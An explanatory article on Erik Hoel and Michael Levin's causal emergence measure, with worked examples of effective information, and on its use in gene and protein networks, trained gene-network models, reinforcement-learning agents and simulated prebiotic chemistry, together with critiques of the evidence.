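# Michael Levin and Erik Hoel on causal emergence in biological networks

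## The collaboration and its measure of emergence

Causal emergence is a proposed way of measuring whether a coarse description of a system can give more information about what causes what than a detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the idea with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hoel later worked on it with the developmental biologist Michael Levin at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University. Biologists usually assume that the best model of a network of genes and proteins in a living cell is the one with the most molecular detail. Hoel and Levin wanted to test that assumption with a calculation.

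Levin studies how cells build and repair bodies, particularly how they use electricity to do it. Many kinds of cells, not only neurons, keep a voltage across their membranes. This voltage is a coarse quantity because many different combinations of open and closed ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) produce the same voltage. An experimenter can set the voltage directly by injecting current, without choosing which channels open. In *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems*, Hoel and Levin (2020) used this case as their first example of a control point above the level of single molecules.

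Hoel came from research on consciousness. Hoel's doctoral supervisor, Tononi, founded integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system acts as a whole. Effective information, which is central to the Tufts work, began as one step in that theory's calculations. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi turned it into a measure of emergence in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), which was reprinted as the first chapter of Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). Hoel's ambition went beyond neuroscience. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel, by then a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia University, called causal emergence "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real", where an agent is something with intentions and goals. This idea would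 appeal to Levin, who describes cells as working towards large-scale anatomical goals that no single cell or molecule defines.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project. It describes the work as combining Hoel's information theory with Levin's research on bioelectricity outside the nervous system, with theory and laboratory experiments meant to inform each other. Money also came from the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, which funds the Tufts centre, and from the US Army Research Office and the John Templeton Foundation.

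Hoel and Levin published three papers together, all of them computational. The 2020 paper is a guide for biologists that uses gene networks as examples. In *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory* (2021), Surama Biswas, Santosh Manicka, Hoel and Levin searched for memory, including Pavlovian memory, in models of gene networks. Then, in *Evolution and emergence* (2021), Brennan Klein, Hoel and colleagues, with Levin as the last author, compared the protein networks of more than 1,800 species. Klein, a network scientist at Northeastern University, had already worked out with Hoel how to apply the measure to networks in general. The Levin Lab's *Tools and Software* page lists the code that Klein and Hoel wrote for it.

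### Which scale describes a network best?

A gene regulatory network is a model of how genes change one another's activity. A protein interactome is the network of a species' proteins, with a link wherever two proteins can interact, for instance by binding. A modeller can describe either network in more or less detail. The more detailed description is the microscale, and the coarser one, made by grouping parts or states, is the macroscale. Both terms are relative, since even a gene-by-gene model is a macroscale compared with a description of the cell's elementary particles.

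Hoel and Levin's concern is that even a perfectly accurate, detailed model of a biological network can contain uncertainty, because the network itself does. One gene may activate another only some of the time, and a protein may bind any of several partners unpredictably. If many different starting points lead to the same result, an observer who sees the result also cannot work out which one produced it. In a model full of both kinds of uncertainty, an experimenter who changes one component learns little about what that change does. Grouping components might remove some of the uncertainty, but it also discards information, and only a measure that applies to both descriptions can show which effect is larger.

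### Effective information

The calculation starts from a list of N states and, for each state, the probability of each possible next state. Here, a state's output means this set of probabilities. In a gene network where each gene is either on or off, a state is one combination of settings for all the genes, so five genes give 32 states. In a protein interactome, each state is a protein, and the output of a protein with two partners is a probability of one half for each partner.

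The uncertainty of an output is its Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Entropy is 0 when the next step is certain, 1 bit when it is a fair coin toss, and log₂ N when all N possibilities are equally likely. Klein and Hoel (2019), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, define effective information (EI) from two such entropies:

EI = H(average output) − average of H(output)

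The first term is the entropy of the average output across all N states. It measures how widely the system's next states spread when every present state is equally likely. The second term is the average entropy of the individual outputs. It measures how uncertain the next state remains once the present state is known. The difference between the two terms is how much, in bits, the next state depends on the present one.

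EI is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when someone has set the system into each of its states equally often. Mutual information is a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Real systems spend more time in some states than in others, but Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, defend the equal weights because EI then depends only on the system's rules of change. With observed frequencies, its value would also depend on the data the observer happened to collect.

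The same quantity splits into two parts:

determinism = log₂ N − average of H(output)

degeneracy = log₂ N − H(average output)

EI = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism measures how certain the next state is, given the current one. Degeneracy measures how much different states lead to the same next state. If each of N states has its own unique successor, as in a ring where every node points to the next, determinism is log₂ N, degeneracy is 0, and EI reaches its maximum, log₂ N. If every state is equally likely to lead to any state, determinism and EI are both 0. EI is also 0 when all states lead to the same state, because the next state is certain but doesn't depend on the current one. Since the maximum grows with N, researchers divide EI by log₂ N to compare systems of different sizes. They call the result effectiveness, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

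Calculating EI does not establish that a network's links are causal. Klein and Hoel state that EI carries information about causation only when the links represent real dynamics or interactions. If the links represent only correlations, EI describes only the network's structure.

### A four-state example

Yuan and colleagues introduce the idea with a system of four states. From A, B or C, the system moves to each of those three states with probability 1/3. From D, it always stays at D.

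The outputs of A, B and C each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the output of D has an entropy of 0. The average of these entropies is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits. The average output gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4, so its entropy is 2 bits. EI is the difference, 2 − 0.75 × log₂ 3 = 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into a single state leaves a system with two states. From any of the three, the system moves to one of the three, so the grouped state always leads back to itself, as D does. Because each state has a certain and distinct future, the EI is 1 bit.

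| | Four states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average output | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy of the outputs | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| Determinism | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Degeneracy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EI | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Effectiveness | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The macroscale has 0.19 bits more EI than the microscale. This difference is the EI gain, and it is what Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi meant by causal emergence. The gain appears even though the four-state microscale rules completely determine the two-state macroscale rules.

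The gain comes from the equal weights. In the four-state description, A, B and C together receive three quarters of the weight. In the two-state description, the weight is divided equally again, so their group receives one half. If the group had kept its three quarters, the two-state description would score 0.81 bits, the same as the four-state description. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi acknowledge that they impose equal likelihood separately at each scale and that this allows the macroscale to score higher. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects this choice in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*.

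### When grouping helps, and when it does not

In the example, grouping removed noise, and it can also remove overlap. If the rules change so that A, B and C always move to D, and D always moves to A, determinism is at its maximum of 2 bits. But three states share one successor, so degeneracy is 1.19 bits and EI is again 0.81 bits. Grouping A, B and C drops a distinction that has no effect on the next state. The system then alternates between two states, with an EI of 1 bit.

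Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi found both effects in small simulated circuits. One circuit had four on/off elements, each a noisy AND gate (a unit that responds when both of its inputs are on). They grouped the elements into two pairs and counted a pair as on only if both members were on. EI rose from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and 91 per cent of the improvement in effectiveness came from reduced noise. A second circuit had six AND gates with no noise but a great deal of degeneracy. Grouping them into three units eliminated the degeneracy and raised EI from 2.43 to 3 bits. Grouping time steps can also raise EI. For elements that respond to bursts lasting two time steps, EI was higher when the steps were grouped in pairs than when they were treated singly.

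Grouping also lowers the maximum possible EI, because EI cannot exceed log₂ N and grouping always makes N smaller. The 2013 paper splits the change in EI into a gain and a loss. The gain is the rise in effectiveness multiplied by the new log₂ N, and the loss is the old effectiveness multiplied by the fall in log₂ N. In the four-state example, the gain is 0.594 bits and the loss is 0.406 bits, for a net gain of 0.19 bits. In the noisy circuit, the gain is 0.97 bits and the loss is 0.57 bits.

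Grouping states often loses more information than it gains. If every state in a system already has a unique successor, there is no noise or overlap to remove, so any grouping loses information. More generally, EI cannot exceed log₂ of the number of states. If a system of 16 states has an EI of 3.5 bits, no grouping into 11 or fewer states can match it, since log₂ 11 is below 3.5. Removing noise doesn't always raise EI, either. If A and B move at random between themselves, and C and D do the same, EI is 1 bit. Grouping each pair into a single state removes all the noise, but EI is still 1 bit. Klein and Hoel found the same pattern in networks made of two separate cliques, which are groups in which every node links to every other. Grouping raises EI only if the cliques differ in size. The gain in the first example therefore depends on the uneven split into three states and one.

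The choice of grouping matters just as much. Yuan and colleagues took the noisy four-gate circuit, kept the same two pairs, and changed only which of a pair's states counted as on and which as off. EI fell to 0.18 bits, far below the 1.15 of the ungrouped circuit. All but the smallest networks have too many possible groupings to check, so researchers use algorithms that build up groups and keep only those that raise EI. These algorithms can miss the best macroscale.

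In networks generally, grouping is not guaranteed to raise determinism or lower degeneracy, so Hoel and Levin advise modellers to lean towards reduction and to measure EI case by case. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) has since proposed a new theory that treats the scales of a system as slices of one higher-dimensional object. Its published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, retains the point that most possible coarse descriptions of a system are poor, as when someone groups a computer's logic gates at random.

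Later studies from Levin's group, which train models of gene networks, use the name causal emergence for a different quantity. *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, 2025), which Hoel did not co-author, measured information about a network's future that the whole network carries but its parts do not, rather than the EI gained by moving to a macroscale.

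## Evidence from gene networks and from protein networks across species

Hoel and Levin look for EI gain in biological networks in two of their three joint papers, one on gene networks and the other on protein interactomes. Both papers use the same basic procedure.

### How the search works

The modeller first writes down the network. The nodes are states in a gene network and proteins in an interactome. An algorithm then proposes a group of nodes, and the modeller replaces the group with a single macro-node. Links that pointed to any member of the group now point to the macro-node, and the macro-node's outputs are the average of its members' outputs. The modeller keeps the grouping only if it raises the effective information of the whole network.

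A plain average is enough for a small example, but for larger networks Klein and Hoel weight each member by how often a random walker would visit it in the long run. A random walker is an imaginary traveller that follows links according to their probabilities. With this weighting, it moves through the coarse network much as it would through the detailed one. Without a condition like this, a macroscale could score well just because it misdescribed the system.

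Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Finding the right scale of a network*, recommend a form of spectral clustering to guide the search in networks of thousands of nodes. The method gives each node a list of numbers calculated from the network's links, so that nodes with similar connections get similar lists, and then groups nodes whose lists are alike. It treats two nodes as very far apart unless one links to the other or they share a target, because grouping any other pair cannot raise EI. The members of a resulting macro-node may have few links to one another, as long as one node can summarise their behaviour. Macro-nodes therefore differ from what network scientists call communities, whose members have more links to one another than to outsiders.

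### Mouse and yeast gene networks

Hoel and Levin worked through part of a published model of early heart development in mice. It has five elements: an external signal that activates the Wnt pathway, the Wnt pathway itself, and the genes Foxc1_2 (two related genes treated as one), Fgf8 and Isl1. Wnt signalling helps determine which embryonic cells will form the heart. The search reduced the model's 32 states to 18.

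| | 32 states | 18 states |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible EI (log₂ N) | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Degeneracy | 2.21 | 1.26 |
| EI | 2.78 | 2.90 |
| Effectiveness | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Grouping raised EI by about 0.12 bits, or 4 per cent. Each state in this model has only one possible successor, so there was no noise to remove, and the whole gain came from reduced degeneracy. Degeneracy fell by 0.95 bits, but having fewer states also lowered the maximum possible EI by 0.83 bits.

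The search produced two macro-nodes, both containing only states in which the external signal is on. Foxc1_2 is off in all the states of one macro-node and on in all the states of the other. This is consistent with the total of 18 nodes, since 16 of the 32 states have the signal on, and two groups of eight plus the other 16 states make 18. So while the signal is on, Foxc1_2 alone determines which path the network takes, and the settings of the other three elements make no difference. An experimenter who wants to redirect the network at that point would therefore change Foxc1_2.

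Hoel and Levin contrast this with the usual way of analysing such a model, which is to run it until it settles. Here every state ends with only Isl1 on, except the state with everything off, which never changes. The usual analysis identifies these end points but leaves out the routes to them, where an experimenter may want to intervene.

The finding about Foxc1_2 is more useful than the 0.12-bit gain, but it is modest, because a modeller could read it off a 32-row table without calculating EI. As in the four-state example, the gain comes from resetting the weights. The 16 grouped states held half of the total weight before grouping and one ninth afterwards. The model also leaves out other heart genes that Isl1 acts on, and Hoel and Levin gave Isl1 a link to itself instead. They did not test the prediction about Foxc1_2 in cells.

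Their larger example comes from baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. They took the largest connected part of the state network of a published gene model and grouped its 1,764 nodes into 596. These nodes are states of the gene network, so the result does not mean that two thirds of yeast genes are redundant. Hoel and Levin report that EI rose, but not by how much. The gain could be small, since in the mouse example a 44 per cent reduction in the number of states raised EI by only 4 per cent. They note that networks grown at random show little or no EI gain, so a reduction this large reflects some real structure in the yeast model.

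It is harder to establish whether the model's structure matches the cell's. Maizels and Briscoe (2026), in *Gene regulatory networks*, report that methods for inferring gene networks from expression data often do no better than simple baselines or random guesses. Even if careful experiments made a biologist 95 per cent sure about each of the 100 possible links in a ten-gene network, she could be only 0.6 per cent sure of the whole network. Different networks can also produce the same observed behaviour. This is a particular problem for EI, which gives equal weight to every state, including states that no one has observed in a cell. Maizels and Briscoe nevertheless favour coarse models, partly because fully detailed ones are so hard to establish.

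### Protein networks from 1,840 species

Hoel and Levin expected evolution to favour informative macroscales. Molecules are unavoidably noisy, so reliable effects may need larger units. A group can also survive the loss of one member, and variation among the parts lets natural selection act on them while the organism as a whole stays consistent. They wrote that comparisons between species should show this pattern if they were right.

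Klein and colleagues made that comparison with protein networks from 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea (single-celled organisms that, like bacteria, have no cell nucleus) and 190 eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Zitnik, Sosič and colleagues compiled the dataset and described it in *Evolution of resilience in protein interactomes across the tree of life* (2019). They give the number of interactions as 8,762,166, while Klein and colleagues give 8,782,166, so one digit is probably a misprint. The interactions come from laboratory experiments or expert curation, with no text-mining or computer prediction. For their main statistics, Klein and colleagues used only species with more than 1,000 publications. Zitnik and colleagues applied nearly the same cut-off and had 171 species left, only two of them archaea.

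Noise has a narrower meaning here than in a gene network. It depends only on how many partners a protein has, so a protein with 16 partners has an output entropy of 4 bits. The calculation doesn't use measurements of random binding. A protein that binds 16 partners in a strict order would get the same uncertainty score as one that binds whichever of its 16 partners it happens to meet. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that if the underlying biology is deterministic, the measure still reflects how specific each protein's connections are.

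Bacterial networks were more certain than eukaryotic ones, with a mean effectiveness of 0.77 against 0.72. Klein and colleagues placed each species on an evolutionary scale and found that effectiveness fell along it (r = −0.40). The EI gain from grouping, divided by log₂ of the number of proteins, rose along the scale (r = 0.457), a correlation that accounts for about a fifth of the variation between species. Eukaryotic networks also shrank more when grouped. The pattern held in the full dataset and in the 100 most-cited species.

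### The certainty paradox

Klein and colleagues use what they call the certainty paradox to explain why evolution would make protein networks less effective. If each protein has one specific partner, a signal reliably produces its effect, but losing a single protein interrupts the signal. If proteins have many overlapping partners, the network still works after such a loss, but no protein's effect is certain. A network with only one scale can't be both reliable and resilient. Klein and colleagues propose that evolved networks are both, because uncertain interactions among individual proteins provide backup while groups of proteins interact reliably.

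Klein and colleagues tested the first half of this proposal with a measure of resilience from Zitnik and colleagues. A computer disconnects a random 1 per cent of the proteins, then 2 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. At each step it records how far the network has broken into separate pieces. Resilience runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the network stays connected for longer. Klein and colleagues ran the test separately for proteins inside and outside macro-nodes. Average resilience was 0.543 when the disconnected proteins belonged to macro-nodes and 0.331 when they did not.

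This fits the proposal, but the method may have produced part of the result. The algorithm groups proteins that have similar connections, and when one of two such proteins disappears, the other still connects their neighbours. A fairer comparison would match the grouped and ungrouped proteins by number of links, but Klein and colleagues do not report one.

A cell can also die while its protein network is still largely connected. When Zitnik and colleagues removed proteins that an organism needs to survive, instead of random ones, resilience fell from 0.471 to 0.132 in yeast and from 0.461 to 0.102 in humans. Zhang (2026), in *Resilience and evolutionary insights in PPI networks*, found that bacterial networks degrade gradually until about 40 to 65 per cent of their proteins are gone, then break up quickly. Much of a resilience score therefore measures how well a network stays connected under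 damage that few cells would survive.

The evidence for the second half of the proposal, that groups interact reliably, is the EI gain. Eukaryotes gain more EI than bacteria but start from a lower level, so their macroscale is not necessarily more effective. No one measured whether the groups act as units in living cells.

### Gaps in the protein data

Biologists have mapped some species far more thoroughly than others, even among those that pass the 1,000-publication filter. The figures below come from Zitnik and colleagues, except for the links per protein, which were calculated from their counts.

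| Species | Protein-coding genes | Proteins in the network | Links per protein | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20,457 | 16,439 | 54 | 0.461 |
| Baker's yeast | 6,692 | 6,011 | 69 | 0.471 |
| Common marmoset | 20,993 | 327 | 5.8 | 0.448 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 4,003 | 511 | 3.6 | 0.284 |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* | 1,657 | 356 | 3.7 | 0.267 |

The yeast network includes about 90 per cent of the species' genes, while the tuberculosis bacterium's network includes about 13 per cent. The rice blast fungus passes the filter with a network of only 26 proteins. These gaps affect measured effectiveness because a protein looks more specific when most of its partners are undiscovered. If bacterial networks are missing more of their links, their interactions will look more certain than they are. Densely mapped eukaryotic networks will also have more overlap for grouping to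 remove. Uneven mapping could therefore partly explain both main results.

Klein and colleagues reply with two tests. In the first, they randomly rewired growing fractions of each network's links, and the EI gain fell as the fraction grew. In the second, they built random networks in which every protein kept its number of links but not its particular partners, and these networks had at most 3 per cent of the original gain. The second test is strong evidence that the gain does not come merely from a network's size or number of links. Together the tests also address part of Hoel and Levin's warning that missing or incorrect links can inflate the gain, since purely random errors seem to reduce it.

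Neither test addresses systematic errors. The dataset draws on a catalogue of protein complexes that covers only mammals. If a database links every member of a complex to every other member, it creates the kind of cluster the algorithm looks for. Random rewiring would destroy such a cluster whether it came from the cell or from the way curators entered the data. Rewiring also lowered the gain by similar amounts in bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes. The tests therefore show that the gain depends on which proteins are linked, but do not explain why eukaryotes have a larger gain.

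Zitnik and colleagues found that the link between resilience and evolutionary position remained after they adjusted for publication count, genome size, number of proteins and number of links, one factor at a time. They also compared resilience in yeast and humans using only experiments that had tested every pair in a set of proteins, and the ordering of the two species held in 17 of 20 comparisons. Klein and colleagues report no equivalent adjustment for EI gain.

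Equal weights are another weakness. The data do not show how often a protein binds each partner, so a protein with four partners gets a probability of 0.25 for each and an entropy of 2 bits. If it bound one of them 90 per cent of the time, its entropy could be about 0.6 bits. Klein and colleagues accept that equal weights probably distort the true pattern. They gave random unequal weights to the networks of 50 bacteria and 50 eukaryotes and found that the EI gain changed in much the same way in both groups. The comparison therefore holds if the true weights are unequal in the same way in both groups, but it is not known whether they are.

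### Natural selection or chance?

The evolutionary scale measures how much a ribosomal RNA gene found in every species has changed along the path from the root of the tree of life to each species. Yeast scores 3.736 and humans 3.997. All living species have had the same amount of time since their last common ancestor, so a higher score means that the gene changed more in that lineage, not that the species appeared later. Older networks were lost with the species that had them, so the claim that effectiveness fell "over evolutionary time" is an inference from differences among living species.

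Related species also inherit similar networks, so the 171 species are not independent trials. A single change at the origin of eukaryotes could account for much of the correlation. Klein and colleagues report ordinary correlations and t-tests, which do not correct for shared ancestry.

Even if the trend is real, natural selection need not have caused it. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) describes a process in which systems come to need more interactions without working any better. Harmless interactions appear by chance, other parts come to depend on them, and the system cannot easily lose them. Proteins do seem to bind one another without any purpose. *An inter‐species protein–protein interaction network across vast evolutionary distance* (2016) reports that binding between human and yeast proteins was as common as binding within a species. Selection could not have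 directly shaped the cross-species pairings. *Non-adaptive origins of interactome complexity* (2011), by Ariel Fernández and Michael Lynch, argued that chance matters more in eukaryotes because their populations are smaller. *Nature* later attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014) to the paper because Lynch had lost confidence in the data, though Fernández stood by them.

Klein and colleagues include neutral change in their account, suggesting that it adds noise among individual proteins while selection preserves reliable interactions between groups. They also offer explanations that do not depend on the certainty paradox. Bacteria may have more specific networks because they have more varied metabolic pathways and tighter energy budgets, while eukaryotic cells are large and divided into compartments, which would favour modular networks. All of these would produce the same correlation,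 and the data do not distinguish between them. Selection for macroscales is therefore a hypothesis, and the abstract's phrase, "plausible evolutionary adaptation", is about as strong as the evidence allows. In the same month, Klein and his co-author Anshuman Swain published *A computational exploration of resilience and evolvability of protein–protein interaction networks* with other colleagues (Klein, Holmér and colleagues, 2021). It described the reasons for the link between resilience and the tree of life as still unknown.

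The closest thing to a direct test is Maddamsetti (2021), *Selection Maintains Protein Interactome Resilience in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, which studied 12 populations of *E. coli* over 50,000 generations. Maddamsetti deleted from the ancestral network every protein that mutations had disabled and compared the result with networks that had lost the same number of proteins at random. The real networks lost resilience more slowly, even when the random deletions included only proteins that at least one population had managed without. So selection protected resilience to some degree. But resilience still declined while the bacteria became fitter, and Maddamsetti concluded that selection had not actively favoured it. He could not tell whether selection protected resilience itself or some other trait that goes with it. He also noted that the constant conditions of the laboratory might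 hide an advantage that exists in the wild. His result bears only on the benefit that Klein and colleagues propose for macroscales, because he measured resilience and not EI.

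## Evidence from training, and a second measure

A modeller can measure the same network before and after training, whereas comparing living species cannot show a network as it changes. Levin's group has trained simulated gene networks and artificial agents, and has applied the same measure to a simulation of early chemistry.

### Conditioning a network without rewiring it

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had accompanied food. Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin (2021) looked for associative conditioning of this sort in gene networks whose genes are either on or off. The test gives three genes different roles. Stimulating the first gene (the unconditioned stimulus) changes the activity of the second (the response), while stimulating the third (the neutral stimulus) does not. The modeller then stimulates the first and third genes together. If stimulating the third gene alone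 now changes the response, the network has been conditioned. An algorithm tries every assignment of genes to roles.

Training changes none of the network's links or rules. It changes the network's state, which feedback can preserve. An invented network of four genes, U, N, M and R, shows how this can work:

- M turns on when U and N are on together, and then keeps itself on.
- R turns on when U is on, or when N and M are both on.

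Before training, M is off, so U can turn R on and N cannot. Stimulating U and N together turns M on, and M stays on after the stimulation ends. From then on, N turns R on without U.

Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, extended the search to 35 published models of genes, proteins and metabolites, in which activity varies continuously. They found memory in all but four, and three of those four had fewer than four nodes. However, they counted five kinds of memory, including a simple latch in which stimulating one node permanently changes another, so the total is weak evidence of how common conditioning is. When they reduced the stimulus from the standard 100 times a molecule's baseline level to 50 and 10 times, 52 per cent of the models kept the same number of memories. Randomly generated networks did not show similar memory behaviour, which suggests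 that the biological wiring matters, although all of this evidence comes from simulation.

Effective information (EI) cannot detect this kind of training because it depends only on a network's rules. The four-gene network has the same rules before and after conditioning, so its EI and EI gain stay the same. A measure that detects conditioning has to use the network's actual activity.

### What the whole predicts beyond its parts

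Φr is calculated from a record of activity over time. The simplest measure of this family splits a system into two parts and compares what the whole predicts about its future with what each part predicts about its own:

Φ = I(whole now; whole next) − I(part 1 now; part 1 next) − I(part 2 now; part 2 next)

Here, I is mutual information, and Φ is a practical version of integrated information, the central quantity in Tononi's theory of consciousness. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) explains that in a larger system, researchers look for the split that loses the least information.

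This formula is flawed because it subtracts twice any information that both parts carry. Suppose both parts always hold the same randomly chosen bit and never change it. The whole carries 1 bit about its future, but each part carries that same bit, so Φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, correct this by sorting information into types. Redundant information is available from either part, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Their revised Φ adds the redundant information back once, which gives 0 in this example.

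Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, measure a system's capacity for causal emergence more narrowly, counting only the synergy in the present state. They divide it into downward causation, where the whole predicts the future of individual parts, and causal decoupling, where the whole predicts a joint property that no part has by itself. Suppose two coins land at random at each step, except that a matching pair always stays matching and a mismatched pair stays mismatched. Neither coin alone predicts anything, but whether they match now predicts whether they will match next, which is causal decoupling. If whether they match now instead decides how the first coin lands next, it is downward causation.

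Levin's group has printed two definitions of Φr that do not agree. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, add downward causation to causal decoupling, which matches Rosas and colleagues, although the text and a figure caption attach the word "synergy" to different components. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, instead subtract what each part predicts about the future of the whole:

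Φr = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(part now; whole next)

With two parts, this formula equals synergy minus redundancy and can be negative. The symbol resembles the one for the revised Φ. The revised Φ differs from both because it also counts information that passes from one part to the other. The table gives the results of all four formulas, in bits, for simple systems, assuming random starting states.

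| System | Φ | Revised Φ | Synergy | Synergy minus redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2 copies part 1's last state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the parts match decides part 1's next state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching parts stay matching, but are otherwise random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts hold the same unchanging bit | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both 2026 papers describe breaking information down into types, so their calculations may agree even though their formulas differ. The difference would matter most in networks with a lot of redundancy, which are common in biology.

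### Φr and EI gain can disagree

Unlike EI gain, Φr needs no macroscale. It also weights a system's states by how often the system visits them. Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's method, which weights all states equally, may count transitions that a system never makes. With observed frequencies, though, a coarse description can never carry more information about its own future than the detailed description carries about its own, so Hoel's comparison would never find emergence. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the whole with its parts.

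EI gain and Φr can disagree in either direction. The matching coins follow the same rules as the earlier system with two random pairs of states, so they have no EI gain, yet their synergy is 1 bit. The four-state system that introduced EI has an EI gain, but if it starts in A, it keeps moving at random among A, B and C, so its present state gives no information about the next one and Φr is 0. Results about Φr therefore neither support nor undermine the finding that eukaryotic protein networks have a larger EI gain than bacterial ones.

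Rosas and colleagues use "causal" in a weaker sense, to mean predictive power, when the data come from observation. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) add in *Greater than the parts* that the same quantities can describe the effects of interventions if the probabilities come from interventions and some further conditions hold.

### Problems in estimating Φr

The calculation becomes unmanageable for real systems because they have many parts. In their study of agents, Pigozzi and Levin recorded 64 artificial neurons, split them into two weakly connected groups, and calculated Φr from the average activity of each group. The "parts" are therefore two averages rather than individual neurons, and any activity that cancels out within a group is lost. The method relies on a coarse description, though it doesn't search for the best macroscale.

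They also assumed that the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which let them calculate information from correlations. They transformed the data to fit this assumption better, but 28.53 per cent of the neurons still failed a test for it. A more serious problem is that a Gaussian estimate would miss the textbook cases of emergence. In both of the matching examples above, the correlation between any part's current state and any part's next state is zero, so the estimate would be 0 bits instead of 1. The mutual information formula in the paper also lacks its logarithm, probably because of a misprint. As printed, it gives −0.5 for two unrelated variables, when the correct value is 0.

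Researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy, because for two parts the decomposition has 16 unknown quantities but only 15 equations. Neither 2026 paper states which definition it uses. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, say that the available definitions usually give qualitatively similar results. They are more concerned about double counting. A formula that subtracts each part's contribution separately will subtract information shared by 100 parts 100 times, and can miss emergence as a result. Reducing the system to two parts avoids most of this problem but loses detail.

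### Gene networks after conditioning

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) found that Φr rose in models of gene networks after associative conditioning. A correction to their article appeared in 2026.

The four-gene network shows how fixed wiring could produce such a rise. Suppose a modeller sets U and N by tossing two coins, then checks R one step later. Before training, R copies U, so U provides 1 bit about R and N provides nothing. After training, R turns on unless U and N are both off. Together they now provide 0.81 bits about R, but each alone provides 0.31. At least 0.19 bits are available only from the pair, so synergy has risen from zero even though the total information has fallen from 1 bit.

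In this network, the rise and the memory both depend on M being on. In other networks, strong stimulation could produce a state with more synergy without creating an association. Testing whether learning causes the rise therefore requires a comparison with networks that received the same stimulation but did not learn. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that learning and causal emergence form a feedback loop, but a rise after training supports only the claim that learning increases causal emergence. Supporting the full loop would also require evidence that a higher Φr makes a network learn better.

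### Agents trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Pigozzi and Levin trained neural networks in six simulated environments, with tasks ranging from balancing a pendulum to playing Crafter, a survival game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. They used two network designs and two training algorithms in each environment, with ten runs of each combination. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they froze the network and tested it in ten episodes, for a total of 50,400 test episodes.

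They then tested whether changes in Φr tracked reward. They described Φr over time with features such as its slope, variability and number of peaks, and compressed these into two numbers. They used a linear model to find the direction in this two-dimensional space associated with higher reward. The alignment score compares that direction with the overall change from start to finish, and ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

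Alignment was positive in five environments. It was 0.86 or higher in three of them, but only 0.49 in the 3D simulation of a four-legged body and 0.35 in that of a two-legged body. In Crafter it was −0.95. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that Crafter agents spend longer exploring at first, but they did not test this. Step-by-step changes in Φr had almost no alignment with reward in any environment.

The alignment score would be positive even if Φr fell steadily while reward improved, because the linear model would treat falling Φr as the direction of higher reward. A positive score therefore does not show that Φr rose, and the agents did not necessarily repeat the gene-network result. Φr's alignment scores were higher than those from random projections, but not significantly different from those of standard measures such as entropy and autocorrelation.

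Φr had a clearer advantage in prediction. In all six environments, a model using data from the first fifth of training predicted final reward better from Φr than from any single standard measure. Φr alone did worse than all the standard measures combined in four environments, about the same in one and better in one. Adding Φr to the combined measures improved prediction in three environments and did not worsen it in the others. So Φr seems to contain some information about how training will turn out that the standard measures lack. But the comparison left out the most obvious predictor, the reward the agent was already earning early in training.

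A separate group, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), found a similar link using a related measure in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*. They trained networks to forecast chaotic systems by adjusting only how the output was read, while the internal connections stayed fixed. More training data improved the forecasts and made emergence more likely. When an evolutionary algorithm selected networks for better forecasts, emergence also rose, and selecting for emergence improved forecasts. These selection results are stronger evidence than a correlation, but selection changed several properties of the networks at once. In some environments, networks also forecast well without detectable emergence, but this is hard to interpret because the measure can be zero or negative even when emergence is present.

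### Simulated chemistry before life

Pigozzi and Levin also looked for Φr in a system that isn't trained, an established model of early chemistry called GARD. In this model, clusters of molecules grow by attracting molecules from their surroundings, and the molecules already in a cluster affect how fast others join. A cluster splits at random when it reaches 80 molecules, and the simulation follows one half. Some clusters settle into a mixture that recurs from one generation to the next. These clusters count as self-replicators in the model, although they have no genes.

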